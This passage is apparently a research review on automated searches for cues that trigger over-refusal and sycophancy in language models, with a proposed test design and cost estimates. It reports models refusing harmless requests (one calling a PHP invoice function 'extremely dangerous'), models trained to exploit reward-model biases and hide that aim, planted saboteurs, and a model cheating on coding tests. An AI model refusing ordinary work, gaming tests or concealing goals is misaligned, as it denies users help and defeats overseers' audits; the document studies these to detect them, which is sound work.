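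Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ORFuzz, criticise this set in *DDOR*. Almost half of the prompts in the set ask the model to repeat a sentence, often an openly harmful one. *DDOR* argues that a model can reasonably refuse to repeat such text. The volunteers in ORFuzz's user study mostly disagreed, at least about similar prompts that asked a model to repeat, translate or count the words in a harmful sentence. They rated these prompts 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

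DDOR cuts a refused prompt down to the words that seem to trigger the refusal. It removes half of the prompt and asks the model again. If the model still refuses, DDOR repeats the process on the shorter text. If the refusal ends whichever half is removed, it tries removing smaller pieces. It stops when removing any one remaining word would end the refusal. For example, it reduces "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". The search takes about 11 queries for a typical XSTest prompt and 18 for the longer prompts in OR-Bench. From GPT-5's refusals of OR-Bench prompts, DDOR extracted 994 fragments, which fell into 15 groups such as data surveillance and fake documents.

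Of the programs applied to over-refusal, DDOR comes closest to identifying cues. But the prompt fragments it isolates lose the context that made the request harmless. One of GPT-5's fragments is "obtain drugs", which a model might refuse for reasons unrelated to the original prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fragment is enough to cause a refusal but may not be why the model refused the original prompt.

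Their repair experiment is better evidence. GPT-4o rewrote only the fragment, which ended 52% of the refusals on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 64% on OR-Bench, so other wording probably mattered too. But the experiment had no neutral edits or repeated runs, so it is unclear how many refusals would have ended after any edit, or with no edit at all.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search over attributes instead of words. Their program, SURF, has a long list of attributes that a language model extracted from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model. It repeats these steps, usually for up to 20 rounds:

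1. Sample up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them.
2. Send the prompt to the model under test, and have a judge score the response from 0 to 100 for a described failure, such as "refusing a benign request".
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and make each attribute more likely to be sampled the higher the total score of the kept prompts that have it.

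Suppose three kept prompts score 90, 80 and 70. If the first two mention invoices, that attribute has a weight of 170 (90 + 80). The weights guide the search well, but they are correlations. If the first and third prompts ask for PHP code, that attribute has a weight of 160 (90 + 70), even if the programming language has no effect and only happened to appear alongside something that does.

For four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini), all 75 prompts that SURF returned led to unjustified refusals. The share was 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure the success of the search, not how often the models refuse ordinary users. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a simple PHP function, calling the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". Murray and colleagues blame the request's financial vocabulary, such as "invoice"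 and "voucher", but acknowledge that they can't directly observe which features trigger a failure.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that does return general descriptions. A language model describes what the five worst prompts have in common. The program then tries prompts with only some of those features, so features that don't contribute tend to drop out. Rahn, Qi and colleagues applied the method to 12 principles, including ones against sexism and support for illegal activity, but not to over-refusal or sycophancy. Adapting it would mainly require a new scoring model. The descriptions would still need testing on counterfactual pairs, since prompts that fit a description can share features it leaves out.

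### Audits for sycophancy

Automated audits usually test for sycophancy through conversations. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has been part of the company's assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model reads a short instruction, plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for sycophancy and other traits. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a version with over 170 such instructions, including one about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.

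Unlike Petri, which is exploratory, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher has described. One model invents scenarios, another acts them out with the model under test, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured "delusional sycophancy" in 16 models this way, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model.

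Neither tool is designed to identify the cue behind a sycophantic response. Two conversations can differ in the user's mood, certainty, spelling and story at once, and the auditor changes its approach as it goes. The scores can also depend on the auditor. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that acts out the scenarios could change the results substantially, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that Petri's scores can change with the background material the auditor receives. However, Bloom has a mode with fixed prompts, which could replay a conversation with one feature of the user's message changed.

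In *AuditBench* (2026), investigator agents try to find a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. They must identify the core of the behaviour, so "the model is biased" is too vague to count. A search for cues that nobody planted could use the same standard, but there would be no known answers to check its findings against.

### A proposed design: what to measure

The design described from here on is a proposal. It uses a loop of proposing, editing, testing and confirming, and borrows parts from the studies above, none of which ran the full design.

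Refusals are hard to label. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) points out that a program can detect sycophancy from a single answer token in a multiple-choice test, but has to infer a refusal from free text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, give a workable scheme that labels a response by how much of the request it fulfils. Full compliance delivers everything the user requested, partial compliance delivers a recognisable part of it, and non-compliance delivers none of it. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" and then writes the requested letter counts as full compliance.

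Two people applied this scheme to 100 responses and agreed on every one, and GPT-5.5 matched the final human label on 95. But all the prompts were harmful, so someone would need to repeat the check on harmless ones.

The main test would count only non-compliance as a refusal, and a secondary test would also count partial compliance. The judge should also record the reason given, because a model that lacks a necessary tool hasn't over-refused. Requests blocked by a separate filter before the model can answer belong in their own category.

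The cue might also affect the judge. To reduce this risk, the judge should be given the same neutral version of the request, whichever version the model received.

For sycophancy, the program would ask questions with checkable answers and sort the responses into correct answers, the wrong answer the user suggested, and other wrong answers. Only the suggested wrong answer would count as deferring to a wrong claim.

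### Choosing requests and questions

A search for over-refusal needs harmless requests, and people disagree about which ones are harmless. The 20 volunteers in the ORFuzz study considered about half of a sample of OR-Bench prompts harmful, although the benchmark presents them as safe. They split evenly on whether a request for help with a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display" was harmful.

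DDOR's evaluation found the same problem. Three experts labelled 300 OR-Bench prompts, 150 of them from the supposedly harmless part. The published error rates imply that the experts judged 198 of the 300 harmful, so at least 48 of those must have come from the supposedly harmless part.

The pool should therefore contain only requests that nearly everyone on a panel considers harmless. DDOR's filter could sort the prompts first. It has two language models rate each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and it let through only one of the 198 harmful prompts while discarding 6 of the 102 harmless ones. By design, it also discards prompts with an average rating of 1.5 or less. A search for irrelevant cues should keep some of those, since refusing a plainly innocent request because of an irrelevant word is the clearest kind of failure.

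Most of the pool should be requests that the model refuses some of the time, because a cue is unlikely to change a decision that never varies. One could find them by running each request ten times, keeping the requests with mixed results and discarding the responses. Selecting requests after a single refusal would include some that the model rarely refuses, so the refusal rate would fall on the next run even if the edit had no effect. Questions for the sycophancy test should be screened the same way, to separate those the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

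### Finding cues and editing them in

No single source of hypotheses seems sufficient. DDOR's fragments contain only words from the prompt, so they can include "kill" but can't describe a formal tone. SURF's attributes can describe tone, but they come from one model's training data. Xue and colleagues provide another source, the harmless parts of harmful training requests. They also found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to these triggers in its activations than the ones it accepted.

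If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the origin of a failure. SURF found that Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contained several refusals to give technical details of that phone, and the model seems to have learned to refuse the topic. For sycophancy, the search could start with framings that researchers have already tested by hand, such as "we think", and a proposer could add more after reading Petri or Bloom transcripts.

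For each cue, the program would make two edited versions of a request, one with the cue and one with a neutral control edit. For example, it might pair the cue "Can you help me" with the neutral phrase "I have a question". It would vary the neutral phrase in case any one phrase has an effect of its own.

The two versions also have to ask for the same thing. Replacing "kill" with "terminate" in the Python question keeps the request the same. Another of DDOR's fragments, "create misleading", comes from a request for a misleading email to use in security training. Removing "misleading" would change the request, because the exercise depends on fooling the staff. Two models from different companies could check every pair, and people could check a sample. The program should discard pairs that fail before it collects any decisions.

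### Fixing the relevance rule first

A panel would have to decide which cues are irrelevant before seeing the model's responses, because it is easy to justify a refusal afterwards. A workable rule for refusals is that a cue is irrelevant if both versions of the prompt ask for the same help and answering either could do equal harm.

The panel will disagree about whether some cues are relevant. *Introspective Coupling* looks at whether a model's refusals depend on the user's stated role. That role is irrelevant to a question about spreadsheets, but a question about the maximum dose of a drug may call for different answers to a nurse and a teenager. The program should still test disputed cues, but report them separately from those the panel agreed were irrelevant.

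For sycophancy, a cue would be irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A user's confidence would probably go on the list of disputed cues.

The final step would test the surviving cues on new requests, edited by a different rewriter. This test should include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts, the failures SURF found became much rarer and harder to reproduce. A cue that works only without a system prompt matters mainly to developers who use the model without one. The results could also help people get around a model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk for SURF but expect developers who test before release to benefit more.

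### Why wrong claims are not enough

Suppose adding "I need a definite answer" lowers the rate at which a model adopts users' mistakes from 30% to 20%, but also lowers the correction rate (how often users can correct the model's mistakes) from 60% to 35%. The phrase has then made the model less likely to change its answer whether the user is right or wrong. A search that used only wrong claims would detect only the first drop, so the phrase would look like an improvement.

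Real models do reject correct claims. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." For another sum, the answer depended on the wording. Haiku said no to "Does 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts and to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none of 20. A test with only false sums would have missed these errors.

Training against deference can produce this kind of error. Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as one that asks when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. It rejected fewer true claims when they removed those examples or added ones in which the claim was true.

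Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right also need separate rates. *RAudit* (2026) divides the number of the first by the number of the second, so its ratio depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a model changes a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, the ratio is 9 when it starts with 90 right and 10 wrong, but 1 when it starts with 50 of each.

### Pairs of cues

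Two cues can have little effect separately and a large one together. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests with neither cue, 12% with either one alone and 30% with both. The interaction is the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

The interaction between the two cues is 30 − 12 − 12 + 10 = 16 percentage points. Testing each cue alone would show an effect of 2 points for each, which a search could easily discard.

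In DDOR, Qwen3 30B refused 30% of prompts built around one fragment, 38% of those built around two and 31% of those built around three. These figures don't measure an interaction between fragments, because each group used different prompts and the harmfulness filter removed far more of those with three fragments. Testing for an interaction between two fragments requires four versions of the same request, with neither fragment, each one alone, and both.

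A hundred cues form 4,950 pairs, too many to test thoroughly. Ten confirmed cues would form only 45, but testing just those pairs would miss cues that work only in combination. SURF could help find such cues because it samples up to five attributes at once. Attributes that repeatedly appear together in its highest-scoring prompts would be good pairs to test, even if neither attribute has passed a test by itself.

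### What it would cost

The number of counterfactual pairs needed for McNemar's test depends on how often the cue changes the decision in each direction:

n = ( z₁ √(a + b) + z₂ √(a + b − (a − b)²) )² / (a − b)²

Here a is the share of requests that change from help to refusal when the cue is present, and b is the share that change the other way. z₁ comes from the significance threshold, and z₂ comes from the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.

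Suppose a cue flips 5% of requests to refusal and 2% the other way. Testing 100 cues with a Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.0005, for which z₁ is 3.48. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. Then

n = (3.48 × √0.07 + 0.84 × √0.0691)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,450

Each pair needs two responses, so testing all 100 cues takes 290,000 responses.

Screening the cues first reduces the total to 60,600 responses. Testing every cue on 200 pairs takes 40,000. If the ten cues with the largest effects are then tested on new requests, the threshold becomes 0.005, z₁ falls to 2.81 and each cue needs about 1,030 pairs, which adds 20,600 responses for all ten.

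The saving comes at the risk of dropping a real cue early. In 200 pairs, the cue should cause about 10 changes to refusal and 4 in the other direction, a net rise of 6. But the standard deviation of that net figure is 3.7. If the other 99 cues have no effect but their pairs also flip 7% of the time by chance, about ten of them will show a net change of 6 or more in one direction or the other. The real cue then has only about an even chance of reaching the top ten. A longer screening stage helps considerably:

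| Plan | Responses | Chance of finding the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 cues on 1,450 pairs | 290,000 | 80% |
| Screen on 200 pairs, confirm ten cues on 1,030 | 60,600 | Just under 40% |
| Screen on 500 pairs, confirm ten cues on 1,030 | 120,600 | About 65% |

The smallest plan would be reasonable for finding some of a model's irrelevant cues, but failing to find a cue would be only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The mid-sized plan is similar in size to existing searches. Rahn and colleagues allowed 102,400 queries for each run, and SURF's usual settings imply up to 108,000 for each behaviour and model.

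If several cues could share a neutral version, the program would need fewer responses because it could reuse the responses to that version. If all 100 cues could share one, the smallest plan would need about 31,500 responses instead of 60,600. The Bonferroni correction would still be valid, but a fluke in the shared responses would affect the results for every cue.

Labelling errors increase the number of pairs the test needs. If the judge mislabelled a random 5% of responses, those errors alone would make about 9.5% of unchanged pairs look changed, more than the 7% that really change. The full test would need about 3,900 pairs per cue instead of 1,450. The judge would probably make fewer errors on harmless requests, where most responses are plainly helpful, but a more accurate judge could still reduce the amount of testing more than a better search method.

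Searching for cues behind sycophancy takes about twice as much compute if each cue is tested on as many pairs with correct claims as with wrong ones. Searching for interactions between cues takes even more, because each request needs four responses instead of two. The extra noise also means that detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many requests as detecting a single cue's effect of the same size.

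## How far can the results of an automated search be trusted?

A search can miss a cue that affects the model or report one that doesn't. Researchers can check for false reports by retesting the reported cues, but this doesn't reveal the cues the search missed. To estimate how often a search misses cues, they make a model depend on a known cue, run the search without identifying the cue for it, and count how often the search finds it.

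### Planted cues in image models

Li and colleagues built 130 such models to test SAIA, their agent for studying image models. Each model combines two existing programs. One detects an object, such as a bird, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. The model gives a bird on a beach the detector's full score but cuts the score for a bird anywhere else, by 90% in the strong version of the test and 50% in the weak one. The 18 kinds of dependency include the object's colour and material, its setting, and the age or gender of the person next to it.

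The researchers graded each conclusion by generating images, as in SAIA's self-evaluation, and counting how many scored as the conclusion predicted. The share of correct predictions rose as SAIA tested and revised its conclusions, for both strong and weak cues. The final share was well above that of a version that never revised, even when the researchers ran that version ten times and kept the best conclusion.

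But SAIA uses almost the same test to decide when to stop, so this measure favours it. In a more independent check, GPT-4 read the true description of a model and chose which of two conclusions was closer to it. For strong cues, it chose SAIA's conclusion over each of three alternatives about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage. Revising conclusions seems to help, though perhaps not much. Neither measure shows what share of the 130 cues SAIA identified.

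SAIA did worse when the cue went against stereotypes, as with a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates.

Ten further models each had two planted cues. Five gave a full score only when both cues were present, and SAIA found both cues in four of them. The other five gave a full score when either cue was present. SAIA found both cues in one of these, one cue in another and neither in the remaining three. The version without revision didn't find both cues in any of the ten.

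Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops searching once it has found one cue, but this can explain only the result for the model where it found exactly one. A more general difficulty is that when either of two cues is enough to trigger a response, removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. For a detector that responded to wooden benches or to benches on beaches, SAIA concluded that the trigger was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Refusals could easily work this way, since any one of several alarming words may be enough to cause one.

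### Planted biases in a reward model

Wang and colleagues planted three biases that a line of code can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headings, and using lists. They took an ordinary reward model and altered its scores in two ways, one to play the biased reward model and one to play the judge:

biased score = r(x, y) + b·A(y) + noise

judge's score = r(x, y) − b·A(y) + noise

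A(y) is 1 if response y has the feature and 0 if not, b is the size of the planted bias, and the random noise stands for everything else that might affect a score. They then ran only the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes attributes.

The language model could still propose the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bias. Recovery depended more on how common the feature was. It was best when many responses had the feature and many didn't, and worse when the feature was rare or almost universal. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact rates are uncertain.

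The researchers conclude from these results that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair for familiar features, but success under heavy noise is weaker evidence that the search would find unfamiliar ones. If the scores contain almost no information about lists and a language model still proposes them, that is probably because lists are a well-known feature of chatbot answers. The researchers themselves infer that the model doesn't strictly follow the scores. Its knowledge of typical chatbot answers wouldn't help it find a strange cue such as triple spaces.

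Seven of the 17 candidates in the real search were also rare, appearing in fewer than 2% of the sampled answers. The planted test suggests that the first step would usually miss such cues, so the later rounds, which that test left out, may be essential for finding them.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their search on 40 planted biases, and it found 34 (85%). But they had drawn the planted attributes from the search's own earlier proposals, so the test gives little evidence about cues the search would never propose. If a search proposes half of the cues that matter and confirms 85% of those, it finds only about 43% overall.

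### Audits for a hidden objective

Auditors of a real model don't know what kind of problem to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise closer to that situation. Researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams of people to work out what was wrong with it. According to *AuditBench*, three teams succeeded.

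Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open Llama model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then rewarded the model for acting on all but five of these biases. The model began to exploit those five more often too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

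After that, asking the model about its aim no longer worked. Neither did two indirect methods, which have the model write the user's next message or continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person. In the original exercise, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The model exploited the biases as often as before. But when a user asked why an earlier answer had given a figure as both 3.5% and "1:28", the model called this a helpful way to express probabilities. A search that compares behaviour doesn't depend on the model admitting its aim, so it could still detect such habits, although someone would have to work out the aim behind them.

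AI agents have done worse at the exercise than people did. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time in July 2025. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the exercise to develop the agents.

The 2026 successor, *AuditBench*, has 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. An agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any one of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

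The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

One of the 14 behaviours is a form of sycophancy, deferring to users who are wrong. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs through conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations. But the summaries reduced its success on another behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, from 60 runs to 37, because the agent relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

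These rates measure only what the agent missed. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success, so the benchmark is a poor measure of false findings.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher with an automated auditor had to identify three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work in a group of five that also included models with nothing planted. The researcher classified all five correctly, but only one saboteur was apparent from the auditor's own summaries and average scores. The auditor had produced clear evidence against the other two, but it was buried among thousands of transcripts, and the researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring ones. A search that reports only averages could similarly miss a cue that matters on only a few kinds of prompt.

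### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are usually much stronger than natural ones. Even the weak version of SAIA's test halves a model's score, whereas the natural effects that Arcuschin and colleagues reported averaged 3.4 percentage points. A search that finds nearly all the planted cues could therefore still miss most of the natural ones.

*AuditBench* gives another reason for caution. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal representations, whereas a natural bias may be more spread out. Researchers also have to think of a cue before they can plant it, so planted cues tend to be ones that a language model would think of too.

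However, planted behaviours can be harder to find when researchers train the model to hide them. This matters for an auditor who asks the model questions, but much less for a search that compares decisions on counterfactual pairs. For that kind of search, success rates on planted cues are probably too optimistic. A better test would plant cues that are both weak and odd, for example by raising a model's approval rate by three percentage points for applicants whose street name has an even number of letters.

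Repeating a search on an ordinary model also gives some information about what the search misses. In the five loan runs by Arcuschin and colleagues, the preference for ethnic minorities turned up in only two, while effects of English proficiency and formal tone turned up in four each. If a single run has a 40% chance of finding a cue, the chance that five runs all miss it is only about 8%. Repetition doesn't help with cues that no run would propose.

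### When the reported cue is not the true cause

An edit that changes more than the cue can produce a false finding, but strict checks on edits make the search miss cues. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to test age as one of their hiring attributes. The rewriter made applicants seem older by adding jobs from twenty years ago and younger by squeezing the whole career into three years, so the two versions differed in experience as well as age. None of the sampled pairs passed the quality check, and the program dropped the attribute. That was the right decision, but it meant that this test for age discrimination, an obvious concern in hiring, produced no result.

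GPT-5.2 did this check by rating each pair from 1 to 5 and accepting those rated 4 or 5. A researcher also rated 75 pairs, and the two ratings were within one point 80% of the time. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a pair rated 3 is rejected and a pair rated 4 is accepted. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the researcher in most of the disagreements, so it probably made more mistakes by rejecting real cues than by accepting false ones.

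Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how well their edits isolated the target attribute, and most edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5 mini had also written a third of the edits, and a reward model may react to a difference that GPT-5 mini treats as trivial. In another check, a language model usually guessed the attribute correctly from examples of the edits. This shows that the attribute was the most noticeable change, but the edits may have changed other things too.

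A clean edit can still lead to a description that is too narrow or too broad. The search on the Skywork reward model, for example, reported that unsourced quotations raise the score, when invented details in general do. Edits that add a quotation can't expose this error, because they do raise the score. Finding it requires testing texts that have other invented details but no quotation. A description that is too broad can be checked by looking for texts that fit it but don't score higher.

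Arcuschin and colleagues' reruns of earlier studies show how a description can be too broad. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved loans 4.2 points more often when the application said the applicant was Muslim than when it said Buddhist. When only the applicant's name suggested a religion, the model favoured Buddhists over Muslims by 3.2 points. The description "favours Muslims over Buddhists" was therefore true only when the application stated the applicant's religion.

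A finding may also hold only for the kind of prompts used in the search. Triple spaces generally raised the reward model's scores but lowered them on some topics, and the hiring results come from one kind of software job. Arcuschin and colleagues say they don't know whether the preference for women would hold for nurses or chief executives. A report of a cue should therefore name the task and the kind of prompt, and any wider claim should be tested on other tasks and kinds of prompt.

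### When the judge shares the bias

The search by Wang and colleagues relies on an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide which attributes are undesirable. Suppose a reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, people prefer the flattering answer in 35% of pairs, and the judge prefers it in 60%. Flattery is a bias by the standard of human preference, but the search will discard it. This can happen early, because each round removes up to 30% of the attributes, starting with those the judge prefers most. A discarded attribute can no longer lead to others in the way that the typo led to triple spaces.

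The researchers reply that the choice of judge shouldn't matter much if the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They also checked the final list by hand and published examples so readers can confirm that the edited answers are worse. The hand check guards well against false findings, but it can't recover a bias that the judge shares, because the people doing it see only what the judge has let through.

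The planted test could not have revealed this problem either, because Wang and colleagues gave the judge the opposite bias to the reward model's, which ensured that the two disagreed.

They did not measure how often people agree with their judge about the cues, and other studies suggest that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophancy much more than people did, so a search that used one of them would discard sycophancy. Yin and colleagues found that fake citations misled Gemma 4 26B far more often than they misled Claude Opus 4.6. A weaker judge might have hidden a bias like the Skywork reward model's preference for unsourced quotations, which was one of the clearest findings about that model.

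LLM judges do better on narrower questions. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked eight judges whether a model's reasoning cited an attribute, the best one agreed with people 90% of the time. But people can agree on what a text contains without agreeing on which response is better.

To check for biases that the judge shares with the reward model, people could compare answers with and without some of the attributes that raise the reward model's score the most, regardless of which answers the judge prefers. If people truly choose the answer with the attribute 35% of the time, about 85 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split (at the 0.05 level). Checking 20 attributes would take about 1,700 comparisons, which is feasible for a company that trains reward models on far more. Where questions have known answers, as in many tests of sycophancy, the answer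 key can replace the judge.

### Where the hypotheses come from

A search can only test cues that something proposes, and the main programs get their proposals from different material:

| Material | Program | Main advantage | Cues it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | Arcuschin and colleagues | Can't mistake chance patterns in the decisions for cues | Ones that nobody would suspect from reading the inputs |
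| Scored outputs | Wang and colleagues, SAIA | Can pick up something odd that goes with high scores | Ones that are very rare or very common in the samples |
| Errors | BiasScope | Has correct answers to use as a yardstick | Ones that cause no errors in the test data |

A proposer that reads only the inputs seems to suggest mostly familiar ideas. Arcuschin and colleagues told theirs to pay special attention to attributes that shouldn't matter, such as legally protected ones, and nearly all the effects they found concern gender, race or ethnicity. The models may have few other unverbalized biases in these tasks, or the proposer may have missed them, and the results can't show which. The researchers suggest adding proposals from experts in the field, which their program allows, or refining proposals over several rounds.

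Wang and colleagues discovered the triple-space cue by examining scored outputs, but only because of a chance typo. BiasScope looks for errors on questions with known answers, which avoids relying on a measure that is itself biased. Over-refusal can't be checked this way until people have agreed which requests are harmless.

Better evidence doesn't always produce a better hypothesis. One model in *AuditBench* had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An interpretability tool gave the investigating agent a strong hint by showing it features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the behaviour.

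None of these studies compared the three kinds of material on the same model. A fair comparison would use the same number of queries for each and plant the same cues, including some that a language model would be unlikely to suggest. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to combine all three, because a cue that doesn't show up in one may be easy to see in another.
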